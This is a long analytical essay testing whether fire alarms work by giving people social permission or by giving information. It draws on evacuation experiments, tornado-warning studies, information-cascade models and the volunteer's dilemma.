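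One answer is that smoke is ambiguous. Someone who describes "smoke under a door" already knows what it is, but a person in the room sees a haze that might be steam, and may well think a fire less likely than someone who hears a bell does. But with the figures above, staying makes sense only if the chance of a fire is below 1 in 1,000, and it is difficult to be that confident about a haze that keeps getting thicker. Watching a faint wisp for another minute is easier to understand, though the calculation leaves out that option. Ambiguity can also make leaving more embarrassing because, as Grace observes, the others may think that fear has made a person mistake steam for smoke. So the permission claim also predicts hesitation at ambiguous signs.

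A better answer, suggested by a reader who commented on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, is that people respond to alarms because schools have drilled them to do so since childhood. Few people have ever practised responding to a wisp of smoke. If leaving at a bell is a habit, people might leave for a bell more readily than for stronger evidence of fire, and Yudkowsky could not infer from that difference that their hesitation at smoke was social.

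Training does not clearly favour the information objection. In every drill the bell rings without a fire, so drills should make the bell weaker evidence of danger. If drills still make people readier to leave, people must be learning something from them other than the chance of a fire. They learn what to do, which counts as information in the broad sense. They also learn that everyone else has had the same lesson, which makes leaving respectable. After years of drills, a person might be following a habit, an instruction or a shared custom, and an observer could not tell which from their behaviour.

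The strongest answer is that an alarm specifies an action, whereas smoke leaves people to choose one. Grace points out that even people who agree that a situation is worrying may disagree about how much caution it deserves. Some will want to investigate when others are ready to jump out of the window, and each may judge the others. A rule that the bell means "go outside" settles this disagreement. That explains why an alarm might produce a quicker response than smoke, even though it is weaker evidence of fire, without assuming that anyone was afraid of looking foolish.

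Yudkowsky could accept all of this and say that the bell works because everyone knows the rule. That would narrow the disagreement to whether an instruction would work as well if each person received it privately, which researchers can test.

### Predictions that separate the views

The clearest prediction is about people who are alone, who have nobody to be embarrassed in front of and so gain little from permission. If an alarm gives information, they should still respond to it, and respond more if they have reason to trust it. The permission claim implies that being with others should greatly reduce people's response to smoke but reduce their response to a bell much less, because the bell is supposed to remove the fear of what others think.

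Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, came close to testing this. They told 150 people at Brown University that the study was about attention and head movement. Ten minutes into a picture-matching task, a fire alarm sounded. Some participants had no companion, and others stood beside an actor who either walked out or glanced at the alarm and carried on with the task. Half of the participants were in a real room, and the other half wore a headset that showed a virtual copy of the room, with a virtual companion in place of the actor.

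In Kinateder and Warren's experiment, which tested some people in a real room and others in headsets, 26 of the 50 people without a companion left. So did 38 of the 50 whose companion left, but only 9 of the 50 whose companion ignored the alarm. The real room is the better guide, because 20 per cent of the people there thought the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with 68 per cent of those in headsets. Going by the odds Kinateder and Warren report, 17 of 25 people in the real room left when they had no companion, 23 of 25 when their companion left, and 3 of 25 when their companion stayed.

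This result partly supports both views. Most people in the real room left without anyone to give them permission, as the information objection predicts. But eight stayed, so an alarm does not reliably make even a lone person leave. The bell also did little to reduce the influence of a calm companion. Beside a passive actor, 12 per cent left, close to the 10 per cent who reported smoke in the same situation in Latané and Darley's experiment. Among people who were alone, 68 per cent left, not far from the 75 per cent who reported smoke. Comparing results from two laboratories half a century apart is risky, especially since leaving a room and reporting smoke are different acts. Even so, this is not the pattern one would expect if bells removed a social fear that smoke leaves in place.

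Yudkowsky's defenders could say that an actor who looks at the alarm and carries on working publicly shows that he doesn't think leaving is necessary, which counteracts the alarm's public signal. A fairer test would put several unsuspecting people in a room with an alarm and compare them with similar groups in a room with smoke.

Some evidence also suggests that company matters for social reasons. Participants' ratings of the risk did not differ reliably with their companion's behaviour or help predict who left. If the passive actor had influenced people by convincing them that there was no fire, we might expect lower ratings beside him. But participants rated the risk afterwards, and the study was small enough to miss a moderate difference.

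In *The effects of a researcher's presence during VR experiments* (Siljehav Ozimek and Nilsson, 2026), a student thesis from Lund University, 54 people answered questions in virtual reality until a virtual fire alarm sounded. More of them reacted when the researcher had left the real room. People may hold back because someone is watching them, which would fit the permission claim, or because they trust the person in charge to tell them if anything is wrong, which is an ordinary inference about danger.

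If people need information, a specific message should also get more of them out, and sooner, than an equally public but less specific signal. Suppose one building has a bell and another has a loudspeaker announcing that there is a fire in the second-floor kitchen and everyone should use the north stairs. The announcement should work better. But a spoken message may also carry more authority and give people a better excuse to leave, so researchers would need to compare a vague warning with a precise one in the same voice.

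The matching test for permission keeps the content fixed and varies how public it is. Everyone in an office could receive the same warning, either as a private message or over a loudspeaker that they know everyone can hear. If permission matters, the loudspeaker should get more people to leave. A loudspeaker did work better in the butchers and bakers experiment, but the participants there needed a partner, while a person can leave a building alone. The loudspeaker would also have to be no louder or harder to miss than the private message, or it might work better just because it gets people's attention.

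Researchers might hope to settle the matter by studying unreliable alarms. If people stop responding after many false alarms, they seem to have been treating the bell as evidence and to have revised their opinion of it. In the invented building, a false alarm every 100 hours would reduce the likelihood ratio to 90 and the chance of a fire to about 0.09 per cent. That is just too low to justify leaving, so it would be sensible for a tenant to stay at their desk.

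The permission view also predicts that people will respond less after repeated false alarms. Once everyone in an office thinks the alarm means burnt toast, the person who hurries outside looks foolish again. A discredited alarm gives people neither good evidence of a fire nor a good excuse to leave, so the decline in response cannot show which of these the alarm used to provide.

To separate the effect of evidence from the effect of permission, researchers would have to remove one and keep the other. They could tell a single employee that the alarm is faulty while the rest of the office still trusts it. That employee has lost the evidence but could still leave without looking foolish. Or they could tell one employee that an engineer has just repaired an alarm that everybody else still thinks is broken. That employee has good evidence but no excuse to leave. If information matters more, the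 employee who knows about the repair should be more likely to leave. If permission matters more, and both employees already have some suspicion of a fire, the one who knows about the fault should be more likely to leave.

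## How people respond to fire alarms and weather warnings

*To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency* (Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime, 1991) came close to testing whether a precise warning works faster than an equally public but vague one. The transport authority for the Tyne and Wear Metro wanted to know how well its communication system would work in an emergency. Proulx and Sime carried out five evacuations of Monument in Newcastle, England, the network's most complicated underground station.

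### Five evacuations of one station

An alarm bell rang every time. What changed was the help that passengers got in addition to the bell.

| Added to the bell | People at the foot of the escalators began to move after | Station clear after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 min 0 s | 14 min 47 s |
| Two members of staff | 3 min 0 s | 8 min 0 s |
| Minimal announcements without directions | 7 min 40 s | 10 min 30 s |
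| Two members of staff, and announcements with directions | 1 min 30 s | 6 min 45 s |
| Improved announcements with directions | 1 min 0 s | 5 min 45 s |

When only the bell rang, passengers could hear it and could see that everyone around them heard it too, yet those at the foot of the escalators stayed there for nine minutes. This counts against the idea that a public signal is enough to get people moving. A defender of the permission claim could say that passengers had never practised leaving a Metro station when a bell rang, so the bell did not make leaving respectable. That is plausible, but it means that a bell gives permission only to people who already know what to do when they hear it.

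The two evacuations that had announcements but no extra staff make the most useful comparison. In both, an official voice spoke over the same loudspeakers, so publicity and authority were roughly equal. The evacuation with better instructions took a little over half as long as the other. This favours the information objection, if information includes what to do. Proulx and Sime concluded that passengers need prompt instructions that explain what is happening, what to do and why. If passengers were only waiting for an order, they would not need to be told why.

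Using two staff members as well as the bell cut the evacuation time from nearly 15 minutes to 8. Authority may explain this, but staff can also answer questions and point to the right exit. Staff were apparently not essential when the announcements were good, since the fastest evacuation didn't use them. The one-minute difference between the two fastest evacuations means little, though, because Proulx and Sime ran each condition only once and the people in the control room may have improved with practice. The gap between the bell alone and the best announcements is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

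The paper's title refers to a common worry that frank information will make a crowd panic. The two evacuations with the fullest instructions were quick and safe.

### Alarms that people have stopped obeying

Proulx later worked at the National Research Council of Canada, where she wrote a bulletin for the building industry, *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000). In *Evacuation* (2002), an article in Canadian Consulting Engineer, she and the engineer Ken Richardson wrote that people in large buildings tend to ignore fire alarms whatever the signal sounds like, mainly because nuisance alarms are frequent. They cited estimates from American fire departments that system malfunctions caused 45 per cent of these alarms, unintentional calls 27 per cent and malicious calls about 16 per cent. They recommended telling occupants afterwards why an alarm had gone off, to restore their confidence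 in the system. This advice makes sense if people treat an alarm as evidence and want to know how reliable it is.

They also reported that 94 per cent of building occupants did not know the standard evacuation signal, a repeated pattern of three pulses that Canada's building code had recently adopted. This is a problem for the view that a bell works because everybody knows it means "go outside", although people may recognise a traditional bell more easily than a new pattern of pulses. If most people can't tell that a noise is an instruction to leave, they can hardly count on their neighbours to know it.

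*Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending December 2025* (MHCLG, 2026), published by the British housing ministry, reports that fire services in England went to 252,162 fire false alarms in 2025, of which 169,153 were caused by alarms and other fire equipment. The services also attended 40,350 fires in buildings. The release does not show how many of those fires an automatic alarm had reported, but even if it were all of them, about four in five automatic calls would have been false.

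People who believed they had found a fire were wrong 77,302 times, but their reports still seem more reliable than automatic alarms. The fire services attended 107,283 "secondary" fires, mostly small outdoor ones that no smoke detector would pick up. If people reported nearly all of these, honest human reports were right more often than not, even without counting fires in buildings. This supports Yudkowsky's view that smoke is better evidence of a fire than a bell, although someone who calls the fire service has often looked around first.

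In London, automatic alarms accounted for 47,500 of the incidents that firefighters attended in 2025, or 34 per cent of the total, according to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the automatic calls from non-residential buildings turned out to be fires, so the 15 per cent that Grace recalled is far too high for these buildings.

Because of this, the brigade does not go to an automatic alarm between 7 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. unless somebody calls to confirm a fire. It makes exceptions for homes, hospitals, hotels, schools and several other kinds of building, many of them places where people sleep or would struggle to get out. Firefighters have no reason to feel embarrassed about responding to an alarm. The brigade waits for confirmation because the evidence is weak and a wasted trip takes a crew away from other work. This is the clearest case of a response that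 depends on information, though sending a fire engine takes far more resources than walking to the car park.

A fire risk of slightly under 1 per cent might still be enough to justify leaving the building, since the tenant in the earlier example did better to leave at anything above 0.1 per cent. But many fires are small or on a different floor. If only one fire in ten would endanger a particular office worker, that worker's chance of being in danger is just under 0.1 per cent, and staying at the desk is reasonable. So it is hard to say whether people who ignore such alarms are careless.

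A column in NFPA Journal (2017) describes an airport where porters kept pushing passengers with limited mobility through an area where a fire alarm was sounding. An employee told the columnist that alarms went off so often that porters ignored them unless a radio call confirmed the emergency. The call was less public than the alarm, since passengers could not be expected to hear it. If porters obeyed the call and not the alarm, how public the signal was did not matter to them. The call came from their employer and was presumably more reliable, so they may have been responding to either authority or better information.

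Grace collected about a month of tweets about people ignoring alarms at an airport, in a hospital and in a block of flats that was actually on fire. One woman said she interrupted a meeting at work to tell the men there to leave, and they hesitated even though they were meeting representatives of the town fire marshal. Grace also points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm added. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with calm actors stayed put. These examples show that groups can sit through an alarm, but not how often they do. May (2016), in *Building Occupant Evacuation Response to Multiple Perceived False Fire Alarms*, noted a lack of information about how nuisance alarms affect people's attitudes to evacuation.

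In one of Grace's examples, the social explanation looks stronger. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths killed ten people, all in the restaurant, and by some accounts diners had wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. If so, they may have been reluctant to break the ordinary rules of a restaurant, which is close to what Yudkowsky has in mind. Grace is unsure how well supported this explanation is. She found one report that the alarm rang for four minutes, and it may have come too late to help.

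### The search for confirmation

People who respond to a warning seldom do so at once. Many first look for confirmation, talk to others and work out what to do, which disaster researchers call "milling". The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) calls the time between a warning and the start of protective action the "protective action initiation time". Milling contributes to this delay, as do finding family members and getting ready to go.

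People spend much of the delay on practical tasks that have nothing to do with danger or embarrassment. Proulx (1994), in *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, filmed evacuation drills in four mid-rise apartment buildings with about 100 apartments each. Residents took between 30 seconds and more than 24 minutes to set off, and most of those who heard the alarm took about two and a half minutes. In experiments of this kind, people said they had been getting dressed, gathering valuables, finding children and pets, or looking into the corridor or out of the window to see what was happening. Only the looking counts as milling, and the other activities don't favour any of the competing explanations.

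Residents had also received a memo announcing a drill for that week. For anyone who had read it, the alarm was very weak evidence of a fire, yet many people left anyway. The danger cannot explain this, and neither can relief from embarrassment, since few of them would have already suspected a fire and been too shy to act. They left because their building and the fire department had asked them to. These drills are good evidence that people respond to authority, or at least that they follow instructions out of habit.

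People also mill after phone alerts, on a much larger scale. In January 2018, a mistaken alert told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was incoming, that they should take shelter immediately, and that this was not a drill. UGA College of Public Health's *Don't panic* describes a survey of residents in which most respondents did not seek shelter right away but looked for more information to verify the risk and decide what to do next. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher at the University of Georgia, said that milling also involves "getting a sense of what other people are doing".

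The alert was public and urgent, and it named both the danger and the response. If people need only an official, public reason to act, it should have been enough. Many of them apparently doubted the alert, which was in fact false, or did not know where to shelter from a missile. That favours the information objection. But people who checked what their neighbours were doing may have wanted evidence that the threat was real, assurance that they would not be laughed at for running, or both. Seeing others run for cover would provide both. This kind of milling therefore partly supports the permission claim, and researchers would have to ask people directly about embarrassment to find out how much.

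### Milling in the World Trade Center

The evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 is the best-studied case of milling in a real emergency. An estimated 87 per cent of the people in the two towers got out in less than two hours, but the time they took to start varied widely. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 of those who evacuated. An alarm is supposed to call up what people know about how to respond, but only 20 per cent of respondents had known what to do when one sounded, even though 17 per cent were members of their company's fire safety team.

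Gershon and colleagues linked evacuation time to factors including sensory cues such as smoke, perceptions of risk, and following a group or an "emergent leader", somebody who took charge with or without an official position. Following a leader can supply information, authority and permission all at once. The survey cannot separate these, and it relies on survivors' memories of the disaster.

Kuligowski studied transcripts of face-to-face interviews with 245 survivors of the World Trade Center towers and concluded that people consistently developed new social norms before they left. In an office, the usual norm is to stay and work. After the planes hit, people had to work out with those around them what had happened and what someone in their position should do. This is good evidence that leaving is a social decision, but weaker evidence that people feared looking foolish, because a group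 trying to agree on what an explosion means may not know.

A statistical study of the same evacuation seems to count against the information objection. *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers* (Kuligowski and Mileti, 2009) used telephone interviews with survivors to find which factors predicted longer delays. People took longer to start evacuating if they sought additional information, if they obtained more of it, and even if they thought the event was more serious.

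The better informed may have left later partly because staying longer gave them more time to learn things. Worry can also send people looking for news, colleagues or belongings before they go. People who think the danger is greater don't necessarily leave faster, especially if they still don't know what to do about it. The result therefore counts against a simple version of the information objection, in which people leave as soon as they think the danger is great enough. It doesn't support the permission claim either, because someone gathering information isn't obviously hiding any concern.

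Information seems to work better when it comes with the warning. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) tested phone alerts of different lengths. American phone alerts were then limited to 90 characters, which left little room to explain a threat. Longer messages made people less inclined to look for confirmation before acting. A long message is no more public than a short one, and both come from the same authorities, so this result favours information over permission. However, the researchers measured only what people said they would do, and few people reading an imaginary alert have children to find or a boss nearby.

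The Metro trials and the phone alerts are both evidence that people waste less time when the first message answers the questions they would otherwise go and ask. Gershon and colleagues report that after a bomb exploded beneath the World Trade Center in 1993, firefighters making a final sweep of the towers found workers at their desks six hours after the first order to evacuate. The workers may not have received the order, or they may have heard it and seen no reason to go. In either case, an order from authority gets people out only if they receive it and believe it applies to them.

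### Whether false alarms reduce the response

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where warnings are more often wrong. People usually shelter at home, where few strangers would see them being cautious. If they do respond less in those places, the loss of a good excuse for caution is therefore a less plausible explanation than it would be in an office.

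The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, they found that more people were killed or injured where a larger share of recent warnings had been false (the false-alarm ratio). A one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent, depending on the area and period used to calculate it.

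These are large effects, and they fit the information objection well. But Simmons and Sutter observed only casualties, and inferred from them that people in places with many false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Such places could also differ in ways the statistics do not capture, such as how hard local storms are to forecast or see coming.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) surveyed people in tornado-prone counties about how they had responded to warnings. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which agrees with Simmons and Sutter. But a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict what residents thought the rate was. It is hard to see how people could lose confidence in warnings because of a rate they don't know about. They might pick up a relaxed attitude from neighbours or local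 broadcasters without forming an opinion about the rate, but then the process would be at least partly social.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Surprisingly, those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay close attention to the weather both notice false alarms and take warnings seriously. The mixed results on tornado warnings give only modest support to the information objection and no particular support to the permission view.

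Direct experience of danger may matter more than a record of false alarms. *Behavioural responses to fire alarm in high-rise buildings in Hong Kong* surveyed 327 people and compared those who had been through a building fire with those who had not. People with experience of a fire appeared likely to respond sooner, while some of the others said they would take the bell for a false alarm or a test. This also favours the view that alarms add evidence, because having been in a fire changes what a person thinks an alarm might mean but doesn't obviously make it less embarrassing to leave. However, respondents were predicting their own reactions, and their predictions may be wrong.

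The clearest evidence on how reliability affects responses comes from the laboratory, where researchers can fix the rate of false alarms and tell people what it is. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off. Either 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students matched the share of alarms they answered to the share that were true, answering roughly a quarter when a quarter were true, for example. Most of the others answered nearly all or nearly none.

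Nobody in this experiment needed permission to answer an alarm, so the result shows that reliability can affect people without any help from embarrassment. It is strong evidence for that part of the information objection. It does not show that people use the information well. Suppose a student gets one point for answering a true alarm or ignoring a false one, and cannot tell them apart. If 75 per cent are true, answering every alarm earns a point 75 per cent of the time. Matching earns a point only 62.5 per cent of the time:

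0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Fire alarms must also work in some way this experiment leaves out. If office workers in London matched their responses to the reliability of the alarms, they would leave for fewer than one alarm in a hundred. Yet when Kinateder and Warren set off an alarm in a real room, about two thirds of the people who were alone walked out. They may have overestimated how reliable alarms are, or thought that even a small chance of a fire justified a short walk. They may also have done what years of drills had taught them, whatever they thought the chance of a fire was.

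## When waiting is a reasonable response to doubt

Embarrassment could explain why few people in Kinateder and Warren's experiment left when they were beside a calm actor. But people who don't care about looking foolish might also hold back in company, because other people's calm can be a reason to think there is no fire, and their presence can be a reason to think somebody else will deal with it. Economists and psychologists have modelled such hesitation, and what an alarm does depends on which model is right.

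### Two calm companions

Suppose a woman in a waiting room notices a haze, and the chance that such a haze comes from a fire is 10 per cent. Anyone who looks at the haze finds it either worrying or reassuring, and is right 70 per cent of the time. Leaving causes her 1 unit of trouble and staying through a fire would cause her 10, so she is better off leaving when the chance of a fire is above 10 per cent.

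The haze worries her. A worrying reading is 7/3 times as likely in a fire as without one (0.7/0.3). It therefore raises the chance of a fire to about 21 per cent, and if she is alone, she leaves.

Now put two other people in the room, both of whom look calm. She assumes that each has examined the haze independently and found it reassuring. A reassuring reading multiplies the odds by 3/7, so her odds of a fire become

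(1/9) × (7/3) × (3/7) × (3/7) = 1/21

At odds of 1/21, the chance of a fire is about 4.5 per cent, and she stays. Then an alarm rings. It is ten times as likely to ring when there is a fire as when there isn't, so the odds rise to 10/21, a chance of about 32 per cent, and she leaves.

She hesitated over the smoke when she was with other people, and left when the bell rang. Yudkowsky attributes this behaviour to a fear of looking foolish, but she was thinking only about the fire. This is the simplest form of the rational doubt objection.

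Yudkowsky could dispute the condition that the alarm is stronger evidence than one person's reading of the smoke. With these stakes, she leaves only if it is stronger, and he thinks it is weaker. If readings of the smoke were right 95 per cent of the time, each would have a likelihood ratio of 19. Her companions' calm would then be much stronger evidence against a fire, and she would stay despite an alarm with a ratio of 10. So the calculation can explain why people hesitate at a faint haze and leave when an alarm rings, but not why they would do so when the smoke is unmistakable.

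### Companions who are also waiting

The woman may also be wrong about her companions. Perhaps the haze worries them too, and they are sitting still to see what she does. If they would have sat still whatever they saw, their calm is equally likely with or without a fire, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The chance of a fire then stays near 21 per cent, and she ought to leave.

There are cases in between. Let h be the share of worried people who look calm anyway. The likelihood ratio of one calm companion is then

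(0.3 + 0.7h) / (0.7 + 0.3h)

If half of worried people look calm, seeing two calm companions lowers the chance of a fire only to about 13 per cent, which is still high enough to justify leaving. Staying makes sense only if that share, h, is below about 31 per cent, so even modest concealment makes calm a poor reason to stay.

If the companions are hiding their worry out of embarrassment, this is a case of pluralistic ignorance. Yudkowsky would then be right about the companions, but not about her, because her doubt is sincere.

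People do make related mistakes. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe "correlation neglect", which means treating several people's actions as independent evidence when they have a common source. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) reviews laboratory tests of this. In a game by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, players could see every earlier choice. Many responded sensibly, but some counted redundant choices as new evidence. When the network was more complicated, assuming that players were naive fitted more of their choices than assuming that they were rational.

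A small room is more like the simple game, except that people can't see when the others made up their minds, or whether they have. So the mistake is plausible but probably not universal. Kinateder and Warren's results also provide little support for the theory, since participants with a calm companion did not reliably rate the risk lower.

### How a crowd stops learning

In an information cascade, each person sensibly follows those before them regardless of their own evidence, so their choices stop revealing that evidence. The standard model comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. People in the model choose one after another, seeing what earlier people did but not why, and have no preference for conformity.

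In the waiting room, with the same numbers as before, Ann decides first and has only her own reading. It is reassuring, so she stays. Bob sees her stay. If his own reading is reassuring, he stays too. If it is worrying, it cancels Ann's and puts him back at 10 per cent, where staying and leaving are equally good, so he tosses a coin.

Suppose Bob stays. Carol can infer that Ann's reading was reassuring and that Bob's probably was. Even if her own reading is worrying, she puts the chance of a fire at about 7.8 per cent, so she stays. She would also stay if her reading were reassuring, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position as Carol, so a thousand people may stay in the room because of what the first two did.

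If each reading is right with probability p, the chance that the crowd eventually settles on the right choice is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

If each person's own reading is right 70 per cent of the time, people who watch one another would settle on the right choice about 75 per cent of the time, which is little better than if each ignored the others. In about a quarter of fires, nearly everyone would stay, even though a large crowd that compared its readings aloud would almost certainly be right.

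Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in 1992, in which only one of a range of choices is right. Some people have a tip about which one, and each tip is either correct or worthless. Because an earlier person may have found the right choice, people copy that person's choice instead of following their own tips, and the group can settle on a wrong one.

Something similar happens in practice. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites evidence that patients turn down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. A patient who refuses a kidney risks a great deal, and it is hard to see how fear of looking foolish would influence that decision.

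A modest alarm can break a cascade. Suppose a public warning has a likelihood ratio of 2, slightly weaker than one person's reading of the haze. People with worrying readings now put the chance of a fire at about 14.5 per cent instead of 7.8, and leave. Those with reassuring readings stay at first, but they can now learn from who leaves. An alarm with a ratio of 10 is enough to get even the reassured people to leave. The crowd was already close to leaving, and the warning moves people by adding evidence rather than by giving them permission.

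Fear of disapproval should produce a different pattern from a cascade. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity enforced by penalties, or by a liking for conformity, becomes more robust as more people join in. A cascade stays as fragile as it was at the start. A small piece of news that moves a large, long-settled crowd therefore favours the cascade explanation. If people ignore strong news until they see others reacting, they may be afraid of standing out.

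The test is confounded, because correlation neglect can also make a cascade harder to reverse. A worried woman who sees ten calm people and treats each person's calm as independent evidence of safety would need an alarm with a likelihood ratio of about 2,050 to change her mind. If she understood that most of the ten were just following the first two, she would need a ratio of only about 1.3.

A weak warning can also do harm if it comes too early. Suppose an alarm is right slightly more than 70 per cent of the time, whether it rings or stays silent, and people know whether it rang before anyone has chosen. The first person does best to follow it, and so does everyone else. The crowd is then right only slightly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent it could have reached without the alarm. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch therefore question whether health authorities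 should hurry to publish noisy findings. A highly reliable warning doesn't have this drawback.

### Waiting for somebody else to act

People who are certain of a danger may still wait if one person's action would be enough for everyone. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. In a group of N people, anyone who acts loses c. If nobody acts, each person loses L, which is greater than c. Each would act if they knew that nobody else would, but each prefers to leave it to someone else.

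Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, sets out the solution in which everyone behaves alike. Let q be the chance that any one person does nothing. People will leave the matter to chance only if acting and not acting are equally costly on average. Acting costs c. Doing nothing costs L if the other N − 1 people also do nothing. So

c = L × q^(N−1)

and the chance that nobody acts is

q^N = (c/L)^(N/(N−1))

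Suppose c is a tenth of L. A person alone always acts. In a group of two, each person acts 90 per cent of the time, and the chance that neither does is 1 per cent. In a group of ten, each acts only about 23 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody does is about 7.7 per cent. In this model, then, larger groups are less safe, even though everyone in them knows about the danger and nobody is shy.

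An alarm can help here by making the danger seem greater. If it multiplies the expected loss by ten, the chance that none of the ten people acts falls to about 0.6 per cent. An alarm that calls the fire brigade automatically is better still, because nobody has to volunteer. But an alarm could also make each person less likely to call, because they would know that the others had heard it.

In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker report three experiments on how people respond to such knowledge. Steven Pinker describes the set-up in an extract from his 2025 book, published in Behavioral Scientist. Participants imagined being merchants, in groups of two or five. On some days the marketplace owner needed help, and a merchant who volunteered gave up half the day's earnings. If nobody volunteered, every merchant lost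 the whole day's earnings.

As in the game with butchers and bakers, the news came by messenger or over a loudspeaker. Merchants who had only heard privately that the owner needed help tended to volunteer. They tended to shirk when they also knew that another merchant had heard but didn't know that they had heard too. The other merchant would seem to have no one to rely on, and so would have to help. With one more layer of knowledge about what the other knew, merchants went back to volunteering, and with another they went back to shirking.

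When the loudspeaker made the need common knowledge, the rate of volunteering was between these extremes. Common knowledge also produced the classic bystander effect, since people helped less in groups of five than in groups of two. When knowledge was private or only partly shared, group size made little or no difference.

This result is a problem for the view that common knowledge gets people to act. A loudspeaker made the bakers far more willing to take a risk, but it made the merchants less willing to help than a private message did. The bakers needed a partner, while only one merchant had to volunteer. Whether a public signal encourages people to act therefore depends on whether other people's action makes their own more useful or less necessary. However, the merchants were imaginary, and the messengers spelled out who knew what, whereas people in a smoky room have to guess what others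 know.

In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) ran an experiment with real stakes. One participant, the "victim", steadily lost money until someone in a group of one, two or four bystanders paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. The bystanders knew exactly how much help the victim needed, so they had no reason to fear misjudging the situation or to look to others for clues about it.

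Most people who were alone with a victim helped immediately. In pairs, most waited several seconds, and in groups of four they waited longer. People in larger groups were also less likely to help at all. A weaker sense of responsibility might explain why fewer people helped, but Campos-Mercade argues that it cannot explain why those who did help took longer. People who hope someone else will help first have a good reason to delay.

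However, contrary to the model's prediction, victims got help sooner and more often when there were more bystanders. About 30 per cent of participants never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people. At that rate, the chance that a lone bystander is someone who never helps is 30 per cent, but the chance that all four members of a group are such people is less than 1 per cent.

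Kopányi-Peuker found the same weakness in the model with 648 participants who each made a single decision. In a group of 103, where volunteering cost half the benefit, the model predicts that fewer than 1 per cent will volunteer, with about an even chance that nobody will. In fact, 21 per cent volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer.

Videos of real incidents support the same conclusion. The Press Herald reports that Richard Philpot and his team studied videos from three cities and found that at least one bystander helped in 91 per cent of cases. Each additional bystander raised the odds of help by roughly 10 per cent. So the volunteer's dilemma explains why an individual in a group might hang back, but it underestimates the chance that someone in the group will help.

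Hoping for a volunteer also explains why people don't report a fire much better than why they don't flee one. One telephone call can bring the fire brigade for everybody, and one person can look under the door and tell the rest, but nobody escapes a fire because someone else has gone outside. When people stay in their seats as a room fills with smoke, this hope can explain why they haven't reported the smoke, but not why they haven't left.

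### The same pattern from embarrassment

None of this rules out embarrassment, which can produce the same bystander effect without any help from the other mechanisms. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, model people who think only about how others will receive their action. If each of N onlookers has a chance r of disapproving, the chance that at least one does is

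s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Suppose r is 12 per cent, and a person minds disapproval twice as much as they enjoy a good reception. They will act only if s is below one third. With three onlookers, s is about 32 per cent and they act, but with four it is 40 per cent and they don't. In this model, the permission claim is that an alarm works by reducing r.

Ng and Clifton compared their model with 42 experimental and observational studies. They note that the bystander effect shrinks or reverses when a situation is clearly dangerous and the witnesses are able to help, and suggest that social risk may therefore be the main cause. But clear danger should weaken the effect whether people had been embarrassed or unsure, because a person who can plainly see a fire also has less need to check other people's faces. That groups respond less than individuals is therefore poor evidence for any one explanation.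 Experiments that remove one motive, as Campos-Mercade's did, are more useful, although removing embarrassment in the laboratory doesn't show how much of it people feel in an ordinary room.

### When another minute is worth its cost

People in the cascade model must make one final choice, but someone in a waiting room can watch for another minute and then decide. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Whether waiting is sensible depends on what the person might learn and what harm the delay might do.

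The woman alone with the haze puts the chance of a fire at 21 per cent. If she leaves now, she loses 1 unit. She gains nothing by waiting for a second look if it would be no more reliable than the first, because even a reassuring result would only bring the chance back to 10 per cent, where staying is no better than leaving.

Suppose that in a minute the haze will either thicken or clear, and that her second reading will be right 90 per cent of the time. That reading has about a 74 per cent chance of indicating no fire. If it does, the chance of a fire falls to 2.8 per cent and she can stay. Leaving aside any harm from the delay, waiting reduces her expected loss from 1 unit to about 0.47.

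The delay hurts her if there is a fire and she leaves a minute late, which has a probability of about 18.5 per cent. If d is the extra harm from that minute, waiting is worthwhile when

0.185d < 0.53

so d must be below about 2.9 units, or a little under a third of the harm of staying throughout. A minute's watching could be sensible if the source is likely to be a smouldering wastebasket, and reckless if the fire could block the only exit.

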